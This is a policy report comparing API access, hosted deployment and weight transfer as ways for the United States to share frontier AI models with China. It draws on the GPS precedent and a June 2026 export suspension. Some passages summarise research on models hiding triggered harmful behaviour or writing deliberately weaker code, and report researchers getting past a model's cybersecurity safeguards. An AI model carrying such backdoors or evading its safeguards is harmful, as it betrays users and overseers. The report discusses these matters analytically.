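# API access, hosted deployment or weight transfer: ways for a leading AI power to share frontier models with rival states

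## What are the three kinds of offer, and why would a leader make one to a rival?

A state whose companies build the most capable AI models can keep them from a rival state or offer the rival some use of them in exchange for something it wants. The leading state could make three kinds of offer. It could let the rival use a model over a network, allow the model to run on machines inside the rival's territory while keeping some control over it, or hand over a copy. This report mainly considers the United States as the leading state, or leader, and China as the rival that would receive the model, or recipient. As of late November 2026, neither government had announced such an offer, although one American company had already received a Chinese request.

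That company was Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos but didn't release it publicly, because the model was so good at finding software flaws that the company feared a cybersecurity crisis. The US government and more than 40 organisations got access. That month, on the sidelines of a meeting in Singapore held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials to give Beijing access. Anthropic refused. The New York Times reported the exchange in May, as Semafor noted at the time, and La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* describes it at length.

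The request was unofficial. According to La Nación, American officials thought it practically certain that the Chinese government had approved and directed the message, but Exame's *China teria solicitado uso de modelo mais avançado da Anthropic* (2026) states that the approach did not come from the government. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said he was not familiar with the exchange, and Anthropic would not discuss it. The officials' view is therefore an inference, though not an unreasonable one, since conversations at such meetings often help prepare for formal diplomacy.

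Anthropic's answer was consistent with its existing policy. In September 2025 it had barred Chinese-owned entities from its services, which a lawyer in China quoted by RTÉ described as the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. Chinese officials argue that Anthropic and OpenAI are wrong to restrict their newest models so tightly, because China needs them to find vulnerabilities and defend its own critical infrastructure. La Nación did not specify a form of access or report anything that China would have given in return.

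### Weights, inference and APIs

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. During training, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse dangerous requests. Running the finished model is called inference. The chips turn a user's words into numbers, combine these with the weights, and produce an answer piece by piece.

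Training a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability at the time) takes huge amounts of chips, electricity and expertise, but copying the finished weights is about as easy as copying any other large file. Inference, or running the trained model, falls between the two, because a single copy needs only a modest number of chips but serving a whole economy takes a great many.

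Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without permission. They can also alter it, and further training can remove many of its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that keep it from helping with dangerous tasks. Some developers give up practical control of a model by publishing its weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model.

An API (application programming interface) lets people use a model without holding its weights. The customer's software sends a request over the network, and the provider's computers run the model and return only the answer. Because every request passes through its machines, the provider can count, record and charge for requests, screen them for dangerous content, or decline to answer them.

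### The three offers

The three offers differ in where the weights are stored, who holds the cryptographic keys that unlock them, who sees the requests, and who can stop the service.

| | API access | Hosted deployment | Weight transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights sit | On the provider's computers | On hardware inside the recipient's territory | On the recipient's own computers |
| Who holds the keys | The provider | The provider, or both sides jointly | The recipient |
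| Who sees the requests | The provider | Depends on the design: the recipient alone, or both | The recipient alone |
| Who can stop the service | The provider, or its government by order | The provider, by withholding keys or updates; the recipient, by shutting down or seizing the machines | The recipient alone |

With API access, the recipient gets only the model's answers, and the leader keeps nearly everything else. The leader can also act through the company that provides the model. CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) describes how a US directive against foreign access led Anthropic to disable two of its top models in June 2026.

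A recipient that uses a model over an API also reveals information with each query. A Chinese agency that used Mythos this way to check a power grid's software would have to send all or much of that software to an American company's computers. The provider could then get access to the list of weak points the model found. This may be tolerable for ordinary commercial work, but it looks like a serious drawback for the defensive purpose that Chinese officials put forward, and it is one reason a recipient might hold out for hosted deployment or weight transfer.

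Hosted deployment covers a range of arrangements that differ in who controls the keys to the model's weights. A provider can encrypt the weights before shipping them, but the machine has to decrypt them to run the model, and its owner might copy them then. Confidential computing hardware is designed to keep data and weights encrypted even while in use, so that the owner cannot read them. It works together with attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of which hardware and software it is running. The provider can check this statement remotely and release the key only if the hardware and software are what the two sides agreed on. Whether this would protect the weights from a state that has the machine in its possession is a much harder question than whether it works for a bank.

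In a weight transfer, the recipient gets a usable copy of the model, and all four facts change. The leader may attach conditions, such as a ban on military use or on passing the weights to others, but it has no technical means of enforcing them.

Within each form, the leader can vary what it offers. It could supply a narrow model for medicine or supply chains instead of a general one, or a model from an earlier generation. It could also add filters, cap the speed, or limit how many copies run at once. These last three restrictions require control over inference, so they are easy to impose through an API and harder in a hosted deployment. After a weight transfer, the recipient can undo the filters, and speed and copies are limited only by the number of chips it owns.

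### What the leader would want in return

An offer could mainly help the leader gain time. A leader with a rival close behind cannot easily pause to test its next model or make it safer, because the rival may catch up in the meantime. A party's lag is the number of months by which its best available model trails the leader's best, and the leader's safety margin is the part of its lead that it can use for safety work without being overtaken. For years American officials put Chinese models about six months behind. After Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, some raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, as La Nación reports, while others recalled how quickly China had caught up before. The margin is thin on either estimate, but it would widen if a rival agreed to slow down in exchange for access to the leader's models.

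The leader's central demand would be a halt to some specified kind of dangerous development, such as training runs above a certain size. To check compliance, it would also ask for inspection, either by people visiting data centres or through hardware that monitors the chips. It would want the recipient to promise not to steal its model weights, and might ask it to stop publishing its own most powerful weights too. According to La Nación, industry figures are already trying to persuade China to do this, arguing that an open-weight model able to break into networks would be available to every criminal group in the world. Chinese officials remain sceptical.

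The offer appeals to the recipient because it provides a share of the economic and security gains without the cost and danger of a race the recipient may expect to lose. But the trade can backfire. A state that expects a reward for slowing down has a reason to speed up first, so that it has more to bargain with. It might also infer from a generous offer that the leader thinks AI will decide the balance of power, and race harder as a result.

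In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), who co-directs the China AI Initiative at Carnegie, rejects outright a related bargain called "chips for safety". Under that bargain, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer also thinks a grand bargain to end the competition is neither realistic nor desirable, and prefers narrow talks on extreme risks. How far his objection to trading chips applies to sharing models depends on the form of the offer. Chips give their owner the capacity to train new models that compete with the leader's. API access supplies answers without that capacity, so part of the objection doesn't apply. Much more of it applies to a weight transfer, because the recipient would acquire a lasting asset it could build on.

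### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Benefit-sharing gives the recipient some of the gains from AI without much changing the balance of power between the two sides, while power-sharing strengthens the recipient enough to change it. Monitored access to a model normally counts as a benefit, like money or a new medicine. Transferring frontier weights counts as sharing power, as does providing offensive military technology or a veto over what the leader trains and deploys. The boundary is blurred, since a large enough irreversible payment would also begin to look like power-sharing.

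The two kinds of sharing can secure different concessions. Suppose the United States wanted China to stop developing its most advanced systems. China would be giving up its main safeguard against American dominance. If it received only API access in return, the United States could later switch off the service, leaving China with neither the service nor a programme of its own. A government that foresaw this would probably refuse. In a tense enough situation, it might even prefer to attack American data centres before the American lead became decisive. On this argument, benefits may be enough for small concessions, but a halt to frontier development requires some transfer of power.

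A strong objection is that if the leader's next systems are powerful enough, it could break any promise with little harm to itself, and China's possession of last year's weights would not deter it. Power-sharing would then fail to reassure China when reassurance mattered most, and the leader would have given up part of its lead for nothing. The strength of this objection depends on how much advantage the best model gives over the second best, which nobody yet knows.

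An offer's effect on relative power depends on what the model can do as well as on who holds the weights. The case of Mythos suggests that even API access can shift power, so the offers don't run neatly from benefit (API access) to power (weight transfer), with hosted deployment in between. According to La Nación, former American officials described hopes that US intelligence agencies could use the model to get into sensitive Chinese networks. If China used Mythos to find and fix the vulnerabilities in those networks, even through metered access, the agencies would lose some of their ways in.

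### Proposals for allies and proposals for rivals

Most published schemes are designed for friendly states. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) sketches a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI at home and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They would also share the benefits of AI, partly to make up for the burden of regulation. States qualify for those benefits by joining, so the scheme mainly concerns allies and others willing to accept its rules. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is broader. It covers geopolitical aims as well as economic development and technological self-determination in poorer countries, but it does not focus on bargains with hostile powers.

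Haydn Belfield is more specific about how a model would be shared. He proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI in a joint partnership, with members getting the resulting model either through a central API or by transfer to a licensed national entity. The first option is API access as defined above. The second is a weight transfer with a legal condition attached. An ally would have reason to respect that condition, because breaking it would risk its place in the partnership and much else. A rival has less to lose, so the licence would restrain it less.

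A leader would have to offer a rival a different trade from the one it offers allies. In one version, the leader would share narrow models that are more useful for defence than for attack, such as tools for repairing software. In return, the rival would commit to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal the leader's model weights. This kind of trade is much less developed than the schemes for allies, but a US–China agreement would need it.

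### Where US–China talks stand

The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. Singer writes that the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. In May 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to begin an intergovernmental dialogue. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) welcomes that decision as significant. The two sides had held a first exchange by the time Xi visited Washington in late September, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

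That visit produced a short text, in which the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council published almost the same sentences with "AI" in place of "SI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. Neither mentions access to models, though the word "benefits" leaves room for discussing it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, named only risks as possible later topics: autonomous agents beyond anyone's control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports.

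Bessent was more specific in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. The Reuters report of the speech, carried in the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), does not mention sharing models. The closest item is the exchange of testing methods, which gives a rival knowledge about models but not the use of one.

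Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI on 20 November but gave no details.

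American policy on technology itself was moving the other way. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent later defended the curbs and said that American laboratories must keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. At his press conference, Trump added that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Taken literally, this would rule out hosted deployment in any new American-built facility abroad, including in allied countries, but not in a data centre that the recipient built itself. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told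 Global Times in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That fairly describes the public record up to 20 November, and an offer to share models would depart from it.

### Four tests

The offers can be compared on four tests. Two of these are autonomy, the extent to which the recipient can use and adapt the model without the leader's continuing consent, and revocability, the leader's ability to end the recipient's use after the offer has begun. These two conflict because a recipient that had given up its own frontier programme would want a model that nobody could take away, while the leader would want to be able to withdraw it if the recipient cheated. Hosted deployment is an attempt at a compromise that both could accept.

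Leakage is the capability that the recipient gains beyond what the offer grants. It can occur through theft of the weights or through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Distillation requires no access to the weights. A high revocability score can therefore be misleading, because ending a service does not remove what a distilled model has already learned from it.

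The fourth test is how much of the leader's safety margin an offer uses up. Suppose a leader is nine months ahead, and the recipient learns enough from the shared model to cut that lead to five months. The longest pause the leader could take without being overtaken then falls by four months, unless the recipient also slows its own development enough to make up the difference.

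## What would a recipient state need to control to count as autonomous?

A recipient would probably look first at autonomy, which covers five kinds of control that matter to a government: continuity (nobody outside can cut off the service), confidentiality (the provider cannot read the requests), freedom of use, including military use, freedom to modify the model, and freedom to inspect it for hidden behaviour. An offer can provide some of these without the others, and the gaps would hurt different ministries.

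### What a government loses without each one

Uninterrupted access matters most to an office that has rebuilt its work around the model. Suppose a customs service uses the model to read import declarations and choose which shipments to search, and then lays off most of its clerks. If the leading power cut off access, containers would pile up in the ports within days. It would be most likely to do this during a crisis between the two states, when the disruption would do the recipient the most harm. A prudent customs service would therefore keep some clerks or a weaker model in reserve, despite the added expense.

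A trade ministry preparing for tariff talks with the leader has more reason to worry about confidentiality. It might ask the model to compare draft offers and estimate how each would affect the country's steel industry. A provider that could read those requests could work out the worst terms the ministry would accept. The provider might promise not to look, but its own government could order it to hand over the records. Even the number of requests is informative, since a sudden surge from a defence ministry at night suggests something is going on.

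A provider can restrict use through its contract, its safeguards, or both. If the terms exclude military work, a navy cannot use the service to plan fuel and ammunition deliveries for its fleet. Some civilian bodies would also face restrictions. A public laboratory developing a vaccine against a dangerous virus asks questions that look a lot like those of a weapons programme, and the leading power decides which questions to allow.

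Freedom to modify a model is valuable when the recipient has knowledge that the developer never had. An air force's maintenance records are secret, so a general-purpose model's training data would include little about the faults of that air force's engines. Further training on those records could teach the model to diagnose a fault from a mechanic's notes. Without that freedom, the air force can only paste extracts into each request, and it can't remove a safeguard that gets in the way.

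The purpose of inspection is to find behaviour that ordinary testing misses because it appears only under particular conditions. If a central bank used a foreign model to write its interbank payment software, for example, someone could have trained the model to leave a subtle flaw in any code that seemed to belong to the bank's own government. Jake Sotiriadis, a retired US Air Force intelligence officer, raises this worry about Chinese models in the Washington Examiner article *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). He cites research led by Anthropic in which models learned to hide harmful behaviour until a trigger appeared, and the behaviour could survive safety training. He also cites a study by the consultancy Booz Allen, which found that Chinese models wrote less secure code when they inferred that the user worked for the US government. Sotiriadis concedes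 that the Anthropic-led research does not prove that Chinese models contain deliberate backdoors. A ministry in Beijing would also have the same grounds for suspecting an American model.

### How the three offers score

| | API access | Hosted deployment | Weight transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | None | Weak | Full |
| Confidentiality | None | Fair | Full |
| Freedom of use | None | Fair | Full |
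| Freedom to modify | Weak | Weak | Full |
| Freedom to inspect | Weak | Weak | Fair |

API access gives the recipient no continuity because the provider or its government can end it at short notice, as the American order of June 2026 showed. Because every request passes through the provider's machines, the recipient has neither confidentiality nor freedom of use. The recipient also has little freedom to modify the model. A provider may agree to train a customised version, but only on its own machines and with data the recipient sends in. Inspection is limited because the recipient can only test the model from outside, and the provider could change it between tests.

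The confidentiality score could rise if the provider ran the model inside confidential computing hardware in its own data centre and used attestation to show the customer that nobody can read the requests. But the provider would then lose the monitoring that makes an API comparatively safe to offer a rival, so a leading power has little reason to agree.

The scores for hosted deployment are for a design in which the provider holds the keys to encrypted weights and the requests stay on the recipient's side. They rest on reasoning about that design, with no record of use between rivals to check them against. Continuity is weak because the provider can refuse to renew a key, although the machines might run until the current one expires. Confidentiality is fair because requests need never leave the building, but the recipient would have to make sure that the channel for keys and attestations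 carried nothing else. Freedom of use is also fair because a provider that cannot see the requests has to rely on filters and the model's training to block forbidden work. Freedom to modify is weak because the provider would want to approve any further training and would probably reject anything that might strip out safeguards or expose the weights. Inspection remains weak because the recipient cannot examine the weights, although it can test one fixed version for as long as it likes.

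A weight transfer gives the recipient full continuity, since the copy works for as long as the recipient has chips and electricity. It also gives full confidentiality, because the recipient can run the model on a network with no outside connection. The recipient has full freedom of use and modification, since it can ignore the leader's conditions and train the weights further on any data. Its ability to inspect the model is only fair, because it can examine every number in the model, but no known method guarantees that it would find a well-hidden trigger among billions of them.

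### GPS was free, accurate enough and foreign

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a government may care about one test far more than the rest. Satellite navigation is the best precedent. The American Global Positioning System (GPS) did well on several of the tests and failed mainly on continuity, yet both China and the European Union spent billions on replacements.

A GPS receiver calculates its position from timed radio signals broadcast by at least four satellites. It sends nothing back, so the United States cannot learn from the signal who is using it or for what, and a foreign army can build a receiver into a missile without asking permission. GPS therefore gave foreign states more confidentiality and freedom of use than API access to a model would.

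The United States did control the quality of the civil GPS signal, and from 25 March 1990 it deliberately degraded it, a practice it called Selective Availability. According to the US government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, the satellites' clock signals and broadcast orbital data contained small coded errors that authorised receivers could remove. Everyone else got horizontal errors of around 100 metres. The military set the errors to zero in September 1990 to support the Gulf War and restored them on 1 July 1991, so the accuracy available to civilian users in other countries depended on American military needs.

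Users found a partial remedy. A ground station at a precisely known position can compare the signal it receives with the one it should receive, then broadcast the correction to nearby receivers. This reduced errors to between one and seven metres, but it could not help users if the signal was lost altogether.

On 1 May 2000, President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would stop degrading civilian GPS signals at midnight, which would make civilian positions up to ten times more accurate. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), he promised to keep the service free worldwide, but also said that the United States had shown it could deny GPS signals region by region when its security was threatened. Lopez reported for Flight International that the Pentagon kept White House approval to resume the degradation regionally. In September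 2007, the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the degradation feature. The official GPS website's page *Selective Availability* says this would make the 2000 decision permanent. A leading power can thus bind itself by building equipment without a particular control, and a provider could do something similar in a hosted deployment. However, the United States could still deny GPS signals regionally, and that was the capability that mattered to a potential enemy.

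### Why China built BeiDou

China began work on its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 1994. It spent $2.57 billion up to 2012 and planned to spend another $6.41 billion to $8.02 billion between 2013 and 2020, according to *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (Wilson 2017), a staff paper for a US congressional commission. The total was roughly $9 billion to $10.6 billion, for a service that China could already get free from GPS. China launched the first satellite in 2000 and planned to have 35 satellites and worldwide coverage by 2020.

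Wilson identifies three motives for BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system: ending the military's reliance on GPS, building a commercial navigation industry, and prestige. The military motive came first. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) had seen its dependence on a foreign system as a strategic weakness since at least the mid-1980s, while the big commercial effort began only after the United States stopped degrading the civil signal. The concern probably grew in 1993, when the Chinese cargo ship Yinhe was stranded in the Indian Ocean for 24 days during a stand-off with the United States, and China alleged that the Americans had jammed its GPS. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou And Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation*, work on BeiDou began immediately afterwards.

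People often tell a more dramatic story instead of this history. In 1996, during a crisis over Taiwan, the PLA fired three missiles into the sea near the island. A retired senior officer later told Chan (2009), for the South China Morning Post report *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, that the first hit its target but the PLA lost track of the other two. He blamed a GPS disruption and said the humiliation had made China resolve to build a global system whatever the cost. Goward (2023), in *GPS & China's "Unforgettable Humiliation"*, opened a navigation conference with this story.

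The evidence for it is thin. Chan's source was one unnamed man speaking thirteen years after the event, and the later accounts by Wilson and the Jamestown Foundation lead back to him. They also differ on whether the PLA lost one missile or several. The crisis can't explain why BeiDou exists, since the programme was already two years old, but it may have strengthened the case for a global system over a regional one, which would fit the officer's words. The documented motive is more useful for thinking about AI. Chinese planners worried for years that the United States could cut them off, even without proof that it had.

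### Why Europe built Galileo

The European Union reached a similar conclusion to China's, although most of its members were American allies rather than potential adversaries. On 10 February 1999 the European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) proposed a European satellite navigation system. The Commission wanted to end Europe's dependence on American and Russian satellites over which it had no control, according to *Prioritise satellite technology says Commission*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. It also had a commercial motive. In March 2002 it argued that Europe should not remain dependent on the GPS "monopoly" and warned that Europe's high-tech industries would suffer without Galileo, as Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* (2002) reported.

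By then Washington had objected. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers about Galileo's implications for NATO operations, according to AFP, which saw the letter (*US Warns EU About Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts*, 2001). That same month the French president, Jacques Chirac, urged EU members to avoid being reduced to a "vassal" in space (Agence Europe, 2001). European transport ministers agreed to pay for Galileo soon afterwards. Laurence Nardon, a French researcher writing for the Brookings Institution, described their agreement as the end of a long debate.

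Independence cost much more than the Commission had expected. In 1999 it estimated €2.2 billion to €2.95 billion, according to CORDIS's *GALILEO involves Europe in a new generation of satellite-navigation services*. France's Court of Auditors later put the total at $11 billion, half of it spent by the end of 2013, and blamed technical setbacks and poor management, according to ITS International's *Europes satellite projects late and over budget*. Spending continues because satellites wear out. The EU's space budget for 2021 to 2027 includes another €8 billion for the budget line that covers Galileo, according to BELSPO, the Belgian science policy office.

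China and Europe built their own satellite navigation systems but kept using GPS. Wilson notes that by 2015 almost 60 per cent of available receivers and chips could use at least two systems, and all of those could use GPS. Once a state has its own system, a foreign signal is a useful supplement that it can do without. This suggests that a recipient might readily accept API access while it had a decent model of its own to fall back on, but would be much warier if the deal required it to let that model fall behind.

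### What Chinese writers say about holding the weights

The Chinese debate about open-weight models involves several of the same tests. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) summarises an article published in June in which the legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei make three complaints about foreign closed models: data leaves the country, nobody in China can oversee the system, and the owner can end the service at any time. These correspond to confidentiality, inspection and continuity. In the scholars' view, a closed model from a Chinese company would keep the data in China and permit oversight, but the company could still withdraw it.

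That last point makes more sense for a bank or a provincial office than for the Chinese state, which could order a company subject to its law to keep a service running but has no such power over an American one. At a roundtable convened by a division of China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, another academic, Gu Lingyun, called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

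Cheung and Wang conclude that, for Beijing, only having the weights allows the government, the financial sector and the military to run models entirely offline, and to test and fine-tune them on classified data. If so, API access is ruled out for the most sensitive work. Hosted deployment remains a partial option, since it could run without sending classified requests abroad but would restrict fine-tuning.

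This is the two analysts' reading of Beijing's priorities, and the most explicit Chinese statements behind it come from scholars. The official documents they cite have a different emphasis. The State Council's 2025 "AI+" plan, for example, refers to helping developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities. Offline possession is a reasonable guess at what the PLA would ask for, but a much less reasonable one for a ministry that wants help with weather forecasts. China has not declared it a condition for any deal with the United States.

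### Weights without chips, updates or skills

Possessing the weights may also give a state less autonomy than these writers expect. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) accepts that a country can copy a weight file, run it on its own machines and keep it forever, but argues that the file is one layer of a larger system and that suppliers can build dependence into the other layers. In 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek running on Huawei chips. Although nobody could have taken the weights back, the government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sotiriadis likewise argues in the Washington Examiner that sovereignty requires control of computing power, updates, evaluation and legal jurisdiction as well as the model.

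Sharma and Sotiriadis write about Chinese models in other countries, so their argument needs adjusting when China is the recipient. It applies strongly to chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China had only five per cent of American computing power, and that matching one Nvidia chip took four of Huawei's. Compatibility is a smaller problem than quantity, since eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day of its release. A recipient short of chips could hold the weights of a frontier model and still be unable to serve it to more than a few ministries. With API access, the leader supplies the computing power, an advantage the table doesn't show. A recipient might sensibly want the weights for its secret work and the API for everything else.

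The argument is weaker on skills, at least for now. Sharma points to Huawei's pledges to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan, which will tie their expertise to Chinese products. But China already has plenty of AI engineers, and they have shown they can build on foreign weights. Many Chinese laboratories started with Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). Little more than two years after ChatGPT appeared, DeepSeek released its own model, which shocked investors around the world.

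Updates are the hardest problem, and the precedent of satellite navigation doesn't apply to them. A satellite system that fixes a position to within ten metres is about as useful five years later, but a model that was the best in the world in January may be well behind by December. Sharma argues that countries become dependent through their need for the next release. China can currently meet that need by training its own models. If it gave up frontier training in exchange for American weights, its teams would lose practice and its own models would become outdated. It could keep using the weights it had, but it would need American consent to get newer ones.

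## What does a provider still control when it sells API access?

API access gives the recipient little autonomy because the provider keeps nearly all the control, so a cautious leading power would offer it before anything else. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford gave this approach its name and made the safety argument for it. His argument starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can keep the file while letting others use the tool, and can allow some uses and block others.

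He argues that releasing part of the file doesn't work as a compromise, because no amount of information enables only the good uses. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't produce any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the whole chatbot.

Shevlane divides the developer's controls into two groups. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what and how much. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those limits by retraining the model or building their own version. An API makes retraining easy to prevent because the customer doesn't have the model's weights. Shevlane was writing about AI companies and their customers, with OpenAI's GPT-3 as his main example. The same controls would work for a rival state, although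 it would object to some that most companies accept.

### One request from a foreign ministry

Suppose a rival's foreign ministry has a contract for a model like Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. A technician sends the model part of the program that carries messages between the ministry and its embassies, and asks it to find flaws an intruder could exploit.

Each request arrives with an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account. The provider can see who signed the contract, how the account pays, which network address the request came from and which models the contract covers. It can refuse the request before it reaches the model, and if it cancels the key, everything that depends on the key stops working. However, the provider can't tell from the key whether the person using it is the one it was issued to or someone they shared it with.

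The provider then checks the request against a rate limit, which caps how much an account can send in a given period. Providers use these limits to ration scarce chips, and Shevlane points out that they also hinder a customer who wants to collect enough answers to train a competing model. In an agreement between states, lowering the limit would be a milder penalty than cancelling access. The leader could halve the ministry's allowance after a missed inspection and restore it once the inspectors got in. It could also slow the service during a period of tension and blame heavy demand. The ministry would struggle to tell whether that was true, so it would be wise to have a minimum speed written into the agreement.

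The request next goes through an input filter, which would probably block it. Fable 5 uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they block clearly harmful requests and also ambiguous ones, such as requests to find vulnerabilities, because an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing. Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that are probably harmless. When a request is blocked, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The notice matters because a provider that switched models silently could give the ministry worse answers for months without its knowledge.

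The leading power could put a rival state's ministry in an access tier with fewer filters. Anthropic does this for selected partners with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Even in that tier, the model may still decline a request because of its training, and classifiers can block answers that contain something dangerous.

The provider then stores a record. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study and stop attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A single request to find flaws looks ordinary, so the provider needs records to notice when hundreds of requests about software that the ministry doesn't own look like preparation for an attack. In this case the record would contain the ministry's code and the model's list of weaknesses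 in that code. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the retention policy, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Following US Government Order*, and a rival's foreign ministry would have much stronger reasons to worry.

The provider meters and charges for the text that each office sends and receives. It can change the price or end the service for non-payment, and its government could cause non-payment by blocking the bank transfer.

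### The suspension of June 2026

A company holds all these controls, but a government can give the company orders. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. About 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including France, Japan and India, had access to Mythos 5, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

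At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about two of its models. Lutnick required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving any foreign national access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports from a copy seen by Bloomberg. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, less than seven hours after the letter arrived. Its other models kept running.

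Accounts of the government's reasons differ. Bloomberg found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick had cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick could have named the risk without explaining why it had become urgent that Friday.

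The government had since learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. That claim rests on the company's own test of its product, although more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. The administration blamed Anthropic's response to the problem, according to a senior official quoted by Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

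On 26 June the government partly relented. More than 100 American companies and institutions could use Mythos 5 again, including their employees who were not US citizens, according to a source quoted in ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Anthropic's foreign staff got access too. Everyone else still needed a licence, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. In effect, the government had replaced a nationality test with a list of approved organisations. A provider can apply such a list far more easily because its records show which organisation holds each account but not the users' nationalities.

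Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to his letter, the company committed to detecting and addressing security risks in the models, working with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and telling the government about any malicious activity (The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but stops harmless coding work more often. It also promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable future models.

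Anthropic's commitment to report malicious activity would matter a great deal to a rival state. If the foreign ministry's technician examined software that American agencies also used, Anthropic might have to decide whether he was defending his own network or planning to attack theirs. If Anthropic suspected an attack, it would have to tell Washington.

### What the allies concluded

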